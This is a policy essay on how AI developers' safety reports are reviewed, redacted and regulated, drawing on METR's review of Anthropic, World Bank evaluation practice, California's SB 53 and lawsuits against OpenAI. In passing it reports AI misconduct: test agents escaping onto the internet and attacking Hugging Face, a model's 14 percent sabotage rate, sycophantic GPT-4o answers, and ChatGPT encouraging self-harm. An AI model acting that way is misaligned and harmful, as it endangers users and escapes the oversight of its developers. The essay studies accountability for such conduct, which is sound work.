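On 27 November Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. He gave the company a week to hand it over or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually. White also conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to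 assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. Byrne also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

White's reason for refusing the first request is not enough to justify refusing the second, because MPs do not build AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, or about MPs deciding later that the public should see the document. In 2018 another Commons committee forced a businessman visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published about 250 pages of them. Byrne's offer is different because that committee had not promised to keep the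 documents secret, but a cautious lawyer would still take the case into account.

Byrne has limited power to insist. A Commons committee can formally demand documents, but it would struggle to enforce the demand against a company whose records and senior executives are in California. Anthropic had also already declined, in September, to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

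Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them. He also urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested, which would turn a request into a legal order.

### Who hears an appeal at the World Bank

Managers at the World Bank have less control over what its evaluators publish. They can comment on a draft but cannot delete anything from it, and the evaluation unit can send a report to the Board without their clearance. Managers can put their objections to a major evaluation in the management response, so a disagreement usually adds to what the public can read instead of removing material, as a redaction would.

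The Bank is much more secretive about its dealings with private companies. Its evaluation unit does not publish its validations of reports on those dealings, even in redacted form. An AI developer resembles these companies more than it resembles a health ministry that borrows from the Bank. Compared with the Bank's practice for such companies, METR's partly redacted assessment is fairly open.

For other documents, the Bank's general rule since 2010 has been to publish information unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include personal records and material that a government or company supplied in confidence. If the Bank refuses a request, the requester can appeal to an internal committee and then to a board of three outside experts. The experts can overturn a refusal that breaks the Bank's own rules, but the decision on whether the public interest outweighs a valid exception stays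 with the internal committee. The Bank also opens some restricted documents after 5, 10 or 20 years.

In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2022) studied whether such appeals make a difference. They collected performance ratings for about 20,000 projects that 12 aid agencies had funded in 183 countries, and looked at whether an agency's projects did better after it adopted a policy on access to information. Projects did better only where the policy let people appeal to an independent body when the agency refused a request.

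Their explanation is that officials tend to refuse the requests most likely to expose poor work. Suppose villagers suspect a builder used bad concrete in their new clinic and ask for the inspection report. The policy has achieved nothing if the official who approved the building can refuse and nobody can overrule that decision. If the villagers can appeal, the official may check the concrete more carefully in the first place. Honig and colleagues found signs that staff changed their behaviour because they expected appeals. The benefits were also greater where local people could organise more easily and where other oversight of projects was weak.

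The study was observational. The agencies chose whether to allow appeals, and an agency willing to let outsiders overrule it may have been improving for other reasons. The study covers many projects but only 12 agencies. The ratings also came from the agencies' own evaluation systems, which are often biased towards favourable results. If openness improved the projects but also made the raters stricter, the study would understate the benefit.

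The lesson may not carry over fully to AI. Villagers can compare an inspection report with their clinic, but very few people could check a safety report against data from a training run. The study also measured how well projects went, not whether reports became more candid. Still, it gives strong reason to doubt that an organisation's promise of openness will achieve much if the same organisation makes the final decision on every refusal.

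### When is secrecy justified?

Withholding some information protects the public, because a risk report that explained how to get past a bioweapon classifier would help the people the classifier is meant to stop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for withholding information. It also cites the commercial sensitivity of some information, such as details about computing power and training.

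The commercial reason for redactions can also be a safety reason. If METR explained exactly how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, rivals could copy the methods and the whole industry might move faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for developers to slow down. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on similar grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

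A fact that would help rivals is also worth money to Anthropic and may be embarrassing too, so if Anthropic redacts it, outsiders can't tell why. The terms don't narrow down the reason, because they let Anthropic remove any non-public information, whether or not it is dangerous or useful to a competitor.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She says the study of how people might lose control of AI is still so young that developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could form their own view of what the evidence means.

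Cotra expects this to help several groups. Rival developers could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could take a proper part in debates about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

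Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had an appendix on methods but left out METR's prompts and code.

Much of the disagreement between Cotra's position and Anthropic's practice is about whether a developer can publish evidence about safety without also publishing ways to build better models. Sometimes this looks easy. A description of how a company reviews its agents' actions would help a rival prevent accidents but do little to make the rival's models more capable. It is harder to publish evidence of how fast research is going, because the best evidence may be a list of what sped it up.

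A result usually reveals less than a method. A rival cannot reproduce a speed-up just by knowing its size, for example, and METR was able to publish the figure of 1.97 that it had calculated from Anthropic's private report. Working only from the public version, Cotra could still argue that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, though the public evidence was probably not enough to settle the question.

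Sharing secrets with more people also makes a leak more likely, and evaluators are a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. These incidents are a good reason to limit how many people see a secret, but not to let the developer alone decide what counts as one.

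### Between full publication and the developer's veto

The easiest improvement would be to describe redactions more fully. METR already tells readers whether the missing material affected its conclusions, and it could also say in which direction the material points. Suppose Anthropic removes three internal measures of research speed. METR might write that two of them indicated faster progress than the public index and one indicated slower, and that Anthropic removed all three for commercial reasons. That would tell readers which way to adjust the estimate without telling competitors much about how to speed up their own work. Readers would still have to trust METR, and the developer would have to agree that the direction was not a secret.

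Developers could also agree to publish redacted passages later. The World Bank's shortest wait, five years, would be far too long for AI, because models change so quickly. Anthropic replaced its leading model after ten weeks this autumn. A delay of a year might be enough for many commercial secrets. By then the evidence would be too old to influence the original decision, but people could check whether METR had described it fairly and whether Anthropic had needed to hide it. Expecting that check would give both a reason to be careful. Details that could help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret for longer.

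For urgent decisions, a regulator or legislature could read the evidence in confidence. Anthropic might worry less about a leak if Byrne's committee sent two technical experts to read the full assessment at Anthropic's office, without taking copies. The experts could tell the MPs whether METR's conclusion follows from the evidence and whether each redaction fits the reason Anthropic gave for it. The public would still have to rely on someone else's judgement, but these experts would not need Anthropic's goodwill for their next project. But a government may have its own reasons to keep bad news quiet, especially if it is counting on AI companies for investment.

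An independent appeal would go further, because it could change what the public reads. Britain's freedom-of-information law provides such an appeal for requests to public bodies. If a ministry refuses a request, the Information Commissioner can examine the withheld document and order the ministry to release it. The law does not cover private companies, but METR and a developer could write a similar appeal into their contract. They would choose someone with no stake in either organisation to read each disputed passage in private and decide whether publishing it would help rivals or attackers enough to justify withholding it.

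METR's "high bar" for contesting redactions suggests that it should not have to start these appeals itself. Each objection strains an evaluator's relationship with the company, so an evaluator that depends on the company will object less often than it should. The arbiter could review every redaction that METR marks as important to its conclusions. METR would not have to accuse the developer of anything, and the developer would know that the arbiter was going to read what it had removed.

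Such an arbiter could do nothing about evidence the evaluator never received. A developer that expected to lose appeals could turn down more of METR's requests for data or keep its most awkward findings out of written records. The contract would therefore have to settle, before any dispute over publication, what METR may see, and a developer that disliked those terms could refuse to sign.

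## Could an AI developer house an independent evaluation unit?

An outside evaluator can assess only the evidence a developer hands over. A unit inside the company could see the records from the start, much as the World Bank's evaluators can read the files of the projects they rate. The largest AI developers already have internal bodies that check safety work, but none has all the powers of an aid agency's central evaluation unit.

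### What developers have now

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing Team in January 2024 to look for ways in which the company's alignment methods and tests could fail. The clearest public example of the team's work is an internal review by two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, published with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The reviewers agreed with the report's overall assessment but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and his colleagues did not accept every criticism, but Anthropic published the review anyway. This is close to the World Bank's practice of publishing two assessments side by side.

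The team's work also helps outside reviewers, who can start from insiders' doubts when they have only a few weeks. METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review to inform its own, and had another internal draft available for its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research. But Anthropic does not have to publish such internal criticism. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff comments on each draft risk report go to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

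The Trust is further from the people who write the reports. Since April, it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed its approval when choosing reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust had not requested an external review when Constantin wrote about the August report, yet METR published two reviews of that report in the autumn.

Anthropic's management very probably arranged both the October and November reviews. Its policy required neither. The policy makes an external review compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had concluded that no model had. The terms do not fit a request from the Trust either. Under the policy, reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. But Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed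 that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire October review, although it removed nothing. That review came out 67 days after the report. METR wrote the November review as part of its larger study of Anthropic's research speed. The Trust may have made a private request, but there is no sign of one.

Managers who arrange a review can also decide not to repeat it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR employees now working in its offices publish. That is an improvement on the October terms. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

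OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members. That September, OpenAI turned it into a committee of outside directors, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that could delay a launch. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee would stay with the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. A separate staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and safeguards, and advises management.

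Google DeepMind has relied on councils of its own managers. Senior executives have chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews models before launch. Under the company's February 2025 framework, this council or another internal one, such as the AGI Safety Council, would approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability.

The table compares these bodies with the World Bank's evaluation unit. The companies disclose little about budgets and careers, so several entries record only that no rule is publicly known.

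| | World Bank evaluation unit | Stress-Testing Team (Anthropic) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Internal councils (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its head? | The Board | Management | Trustees choose new trustees | The nonprofit's board | Management |
| Who sets its budget and agenda? | The Board approves both | Management | Trustees set the agenda, and no budget is known | The committee sets the agenda, and no budget is known | Management |
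| Does it commission its own work? | Yes | It does its own research, but has no known right to commission reviews | It can request external reviews | It can consult outside experts | It mainly reviews work by company teams |
| Can it publish without approval? | Yes | No known right | No known right | No known right | No known right |
| Can its staff return to the units they judged? | The head cannot, but others can | No known bar | Trustees are not staff | Members are outside directors | Members already have other jobs in the company |

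The Trust and OpenAI's committee are fairly independent of management but have no known evaluators of their own. The Stress-Testing Team's evaluators work for management. A developer could therefore come much closer to having an independent evaluation unit by making a team like Anthropic's report to a body like the Trust.

### A unit that writes the summary

Suppose Anthropic moved the Stress-Testing Team out of its research department and placed it under a committee of directors who owned no shares. The board would approve the team's budget and appoint its head for a single fixed term, after which the head could not take another job at the company. The team could read any record and question any employee. It would write the summary of each risk report, and would sign a dissent if it disagreed with a conclusion.

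The summary is the most important part for someone other than the drafters to write, since few people read much further. In the UN evaluations, the gap linked to commissioning was also widest in the summaries.

| Step | What Anthropic does now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | In-house experts decide what evidence to gather | The unit asks them to write down which results would change their conclusion, and can add tests |
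| Drafting | The experts write the whole report | They write everything except the summary, and the unit sees all the test records |
| Internal criticism | Colleagues comment on the draft | The unit also keeps the first draft and rates each main claim |
| Approval | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to deploy | They still decide, but they cannot edit the summary and must publish any objection to it as a signed reply |
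| Board and Trust | They normally receive the report after approval | They receive the draft, the summary and any dissent before approval |
| Publication | The company makes redactions and discloses that they exist | The unit also tells readers which way the missing evidence points |
| Release of a new model | The company publishes a system card | The unit adds a one-page opinion to the card |

The last step is necessary because a risk report mostly covers models the company has already deployed. Without an opinion at launch, the unit would usually be commenting on decisions the company had already made.

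According to Brinsa, Anthropic spelled out the doubt about research speed only in the private version of its August report. The unit could have made that doubt public by reporting in its summary that the speed-up was roughly twofold and that the company might already have crossed its threshold. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up.

A useful dissent would be short and specific. If the experts called the risk of sabotage low and the unit thought it moderate, the unit would name the claim it rejected, give its own estimate and say what evidence might settle the matter. When it agreed, it would sign a statement saying so. Otherwise readers could not tell whether the unit agreed or had been talked out of objecting. Anthropic already lets one independent body write part of a company document. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary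 by the Trust.

The unit should not be able to block a release, because an evaluator who had approved a launch would find it awkward to write six months later that it was a mistake. The World Bank's evaluators do not approve loans, so they never have to judge their own approvals. The chief executive and the board would keep the power to stop a launch. If OpenAI adopted this design, its committee would also keep that power.

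The right to see complete records matters because staff can overlook gaps in their own searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such gap. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts to find the three break-ins it reported in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

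Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident because METR needed the transcripts. A permanent unit could ask for complete sets of records every month, even when no outside review was under way.

### Shareholders and rivals

The World Bank's evaluators answer to governments, which do not usually make money from a favourable report. A company's directors have duties to shareholders, and a damaging report shortly before a share sale could be very expensive. Listed companies have already dealt with part of this problem through internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires them to have an internal audit function, and under the profession's standards its head reports to the board. Directors have good reason to want this, since an internal auditor can tell them about accounting problems before they become public. But companies normally keep internal audit reports confidential, so the precedent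 supports a unit's independence more than its right to publish.

A board could appoint people with no financial stake in the company to supervise the unit. Anthropic's trustees meet that condition. OpenAI's committee is less suitable because the nonprofit it belongs to owned about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring.

Even the Trust depends on the shareholders. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of them could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders with that power could also close an evaluation unit, as Australia's foreign ministry closed its own, and no arrangement inside the company can fully prevent this.

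Competition makes publication harder for AI developers than for development banks. A rival bank gains little from learning why a rural clinic failed, whereas Anthropic told METR that its redactions covered information that "could accelerate other AI developers". An in-house unit would largely solve the problem of access, because at least 200 employees already read the full risk report and a dozen more readers would add little risk of a leak. The unit would still have to leave real secrets out of its published text, but it could describe the missing evidence without worrying about losing access.

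Embarrassment is a harder problem, because a rival's sales team could quote a signed dissent to customers, and a developer without such a unit would have no dissents to quote. Some customers might put more trust in the more open company, but nobody has shown that this would make up for the lost sales. A developer acting alone has no good way to avoid this disadvantage, but a rule that applied to all the leading developers would remove most of it.

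### Too little time and too few people

Models also change faster than evaluators can assess them. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's first review of the report appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after Anthropic had released a newer model, and the second appeared four days before the next release. An in-house unit could start evaluating a model while the company was still training it.

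Many of the safeguards a unit would check also stay in place from one model to the next. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers lasted eleven months, so a unit that inspected the classifiers every quarter would have had at least three chances to find it. The behaviour of a new model is harder to check in the time before a launch. If the unit has only two weeks, it cannot do two months of work, but it can say which tests it has checked and which it has not.

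Working inside a company also exposes reviewers to its deadlines. In January 2012, JPMorgan's in-house model reviewers approved a new calculation method that roughly halved the reported risk of the bank's investment office. The office's London traders lost more than $6 billion that year. The bank's own investigation found that the reviewers had been under pressure to hurry and may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. A unit that reported to the board could resist such pressure more easily, but only if the directors were willing to publish "not yet assessed" on launch day.

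Few people are qualified for this work, and many of those already at a developer own shares in it. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and expects an alarming dissent to lower the share price by 5 percent. The evaluator would expect to lose $100,000 by signing it. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. Anthropic could apply the same rule to its own unit by paying the staff only in cash and buying back their shares when they joined. This would be expensive, but it would deal with the financial conflict.

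The same policy also bars reviewers from living with Anthropic's staff or having family or romantic relationships with them. An in-house unit could follow that rule, but its members would still be the drafters' colleagues and often their friends. Gyges argues that even METR's staff would fail the independence test for accountants, and quotes METR's disclosure that some staff members have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. People who work for the same company would usually have closer ties than that.

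Evaluators may also go easy on a team they hope to join. A head of evaluation near retirement may accept a lifelong ban on other jobs at the company, but a 30-year-old researcher would probably refuse, because there are so few leading developers to work for. The company could limit the permanent ban to the head, make other staff wait two years before joining a team they had judged, and recruit some evaluators from universities and government institutes. Those rules would do little about bias from friendship or a shared belief in the company's mission, so outsiders would still need to check some of the unit's work.

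AI risk also lacks an agreed measure of success. The World Bank's evaluators can compare a project with the objective in its loan agreement, but Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI models might try to undermine human control. The unit may therefore dissent because of an honest difference of judgement, and it and the drafters could both be wrong even when they agree.

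Rating each claim separately would at least give readers a record to examine. If each risk report made 20 main claims and the company published three reports a year, readers would have 60 pairs of ratings a year to compare. If the unit agreed with the company on all 60, readers could reasonably ask why, given that the World Bank's evaluators lower nearly three ratings in ten.

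## Do the law and the courts reward candour?

A developer would lose fewer customers by being candid if the law required all its rivals to be candid too. California and the European Union already have disclosure rules for the largest developers, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. But American states are also suing OpenAI over its safety claims, relying partly on the company's own admissions, which gives every developer a reason to admit less.

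### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes all this counts as a transparency report.

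The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and made risk assessments confidential for models used only inside a company.

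New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Unlike California, New York is giving its financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules, which could matter for candour because the regulator might be able to specify what a summary must contain.

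The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time they release it. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The reports that Reed and colleagues examined did not describe such conditions. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

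| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | A summary of the model report, where needed to reduce risk |
| What officials see in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | The full model report and serious incidents |
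| Outside evaluators | The developer must say how far it used them | Much the same | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU gets the fullest reports, but officials, not the public, read most of them. A European official may therefore know that a developer's public summary is too favourable, while an outside researcher can only suspect it.

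### Which misleading reports the rules catch

SB 53 bans misleading statements, but it can also apply to omissions. Developers must summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so a developer that left out a bad result could break the law without writing anything false. The EU can fine a developer for an incomplete answer to a formal request for information. Under both laws, though, someone has to discover that a result is missing.

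In California that person might be an employee. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a serious danger to the public. It does not cover disclosures to journalists. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it a monthly update. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, and Winshell criticised the narrowed protection in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

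The law does much less to control where results appear in a report. A developer must publish its report conspicuously, but can put a bad result anywhere inside it. Anthropic disclosed the 14 percent sabotage rate on page 130 of its June system card, so it could answer a charge of concealment by citing that page. The attorney general could still argue that the summary misled readers, but only about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most bad advice in conversations about self-harm, for example, falls far below that threshold.

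A weak inference is also hard to punish if the developer honestly believes it. The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, so it would not protect an absurd conclusion. But METR agreed with the conclusion on automated research in Anthropic's February report, even though it thought the report failed to support it. An attorney general would struggle to persuade a court that such a statement was materially false.

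SB 53 may reward vagueness, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A company that had promised a specific safeguard by a specific date would not have had that defence, so lawyers might advise developers to promise less.

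### California turned to older laws

The first big test of SB 53 was an incident it did not cover. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Most categories of incident that the law makes reportable require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories in the same late changes that cut the penalty.

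California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it missed signs that its agents had escaped. The court can now compare OpenAI's assurance with its test logs, which outside readers of its system cards could not do.

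Breaking the older law may also cost more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the unfair competition and false advertising laws, because the company had played down the risks of pelvic mesh implants in its instructions and marketing. The courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. Under the same approach, a reassuring safety claim that reached millions of people could lead to a very large penalty.

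### When an admission becomes evidence

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people towards suicide or violence. The state's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT was safe while it was doing these things.

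Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. No court has yet tested the states' allegations, which mostly concern how ChatGPT treats ordinary users rather than what OpenAI writes in system cards. But the litigation could punish a developer for being too reassuring, as supporters of candour would want.

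The suit that Florida's Attorney General filed in June shows the opposite effect. The *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida uses the warning to argue that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. The report also described OpenAI's attempts to reduce the problem.

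Florida does the same with OpenAI's account of a failed 2025 update, in which the company admitted that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". A private suit, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quotes the same admission. A company's knowledge matters because Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI also said it learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face, and California's complaint treats that statement as evidence of poor monitoring.

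American courts usually do not let a plaintiff use a repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. Many courts do not extend this protection to a company's written analysis of what went wrong. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update therefore carried less legal risk for OpenAI than explaining why the withdrawal was necessary.

Florida quotes one of OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT, but also accuses the company of failing to warn people about its dangers. Both claims can be right, because OpenAI put the warning in a technical report that few parents would read, while its advertisements told families that ChatGPT was safe. Under American consumer law, the overall impression matters more than the fine print. A prominent warning would have helped OpenAI's defence much more than an obscure one, so the courts may do more than SB 53 to discourage developers from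 putting bad news where few people will see it.

Staying silent about a safety failure can cost a developer less than publishing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer discovers a failure that would cost it $100 million if someone sued and won. If it publishes the failure, there is a 30 percent chance of that happening, so it expects to lose $30 million. If it stays silent, there is a 5 percent chance that the failure comes out anyway and that the concealment doubles the cost to $200 million, so it expects to lose $10 million. A $1 million fine under SB 53 would add $50,000 to that expected loss. The developer would lose less by publishing only if the chance of discovery were above 15 percent.

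Hospitals have faced this choice for longer. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) found that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Admitting errors clearly did not lead to a surge in lawsuits, but the programme may not explain the whole fall, because the study had no comparison hospital and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

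Evidence from state laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court is less encouraging. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce surgeons' risk of a claim, and that other doctors became more likely to be sued. One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake they would never have suspected. Even if the apology is inadmissible, the patient can then look for other evidence. An AI developer's disclosures could help plaintiffs in the same way.

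Michigan's hospitals offered money when they admitted errors, which may be why their results were better. An AI developer could do the same for an identifiable victim such as Hugging Face, but it has nobody to compensate when it admits that a model is more prone to sabotaging research.

### Making honesty safer and silence riskier

California makes reporting less risky for developers by keeping some reports confidential. Developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal models every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals each year. These will help officials notice trends, but customers will not learn which companies had the incidents.

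Confidentiality also gives a developer little protection from the state. The office can pass incident reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 does not prevent the attorney general from using them in a lawsuit. Pilots have less reason to hold back when they report mistakes to NASA, because NASA cannot punish them. California could give developers some of that protection by barring the use of a prompt and complete incident report as evidence against the company that filed it.

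The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on the causes of air crashes, but federal law bars anyone from using the Board's reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. A similar rule for AI could keep the text of a developer's incident report out of evidence while leaving the developer's test logs, internal messages and employees' testimony available to the court.

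Such a rule would deprive victims of a convenient and sometimes decisive piece of evidence. It would also need limits, or a developer could shield every embarrassing fact by putting it in a protected report. One sensible limit would be to protect a report only if the developer files it within a fixed time and describes the incident in the summary of its next system card. A developer that left out something important would lose the protection.

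Mandatory audits raise the expected cost of silence by making failures harder to keep secret. In the example above, suppose legal protection halves the expected cost of publishing to $15 million. Silence still costs only $10 million, so the developer says nothing. Audits that double the chance of discovery to 10 percent raise the cost of silence to $20 million, but without legal protection, publishing still costs $30 million. With both measures, publishing costs less than silence. The apology study is a reason to doubt that protection would halve the cost, in which case the audits would have to be more thorough.

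SB 53 does not require an audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a dozen co-authors defend the law as a first step that lets companies design their own precautions while officials check their claims. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns of enough serious incidents. Some of the people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives developers' reports, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it.

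OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. In December, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker proposed a much tougher law for the five fastest-moving developers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would require monthly safety reports and independent verification of them. Monthly reports would leave less time for polishing the wording, but also for checking it.

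Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that takes a different approach, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

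If evaluators needed a licence, a regulator could revoke it when one wrote a dishonest report. Licensing would also make it harder for a developer to pick an evaluator with low standards. But Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified, and that did not keep them honest while the factories chose and paid them. A licence might also keep out good new evaluators, who are already scarce. Congress would probably gain more by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It could then license evaluators as well, perhaps separately for each of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

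The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Whether developers can still be held accountable for misleading safety reports could depend on the wording. If Congress overrode California's ban on misleading statements without passing one of its own, states would have to rely on general consumer law, and broad enough wording might limit that too.
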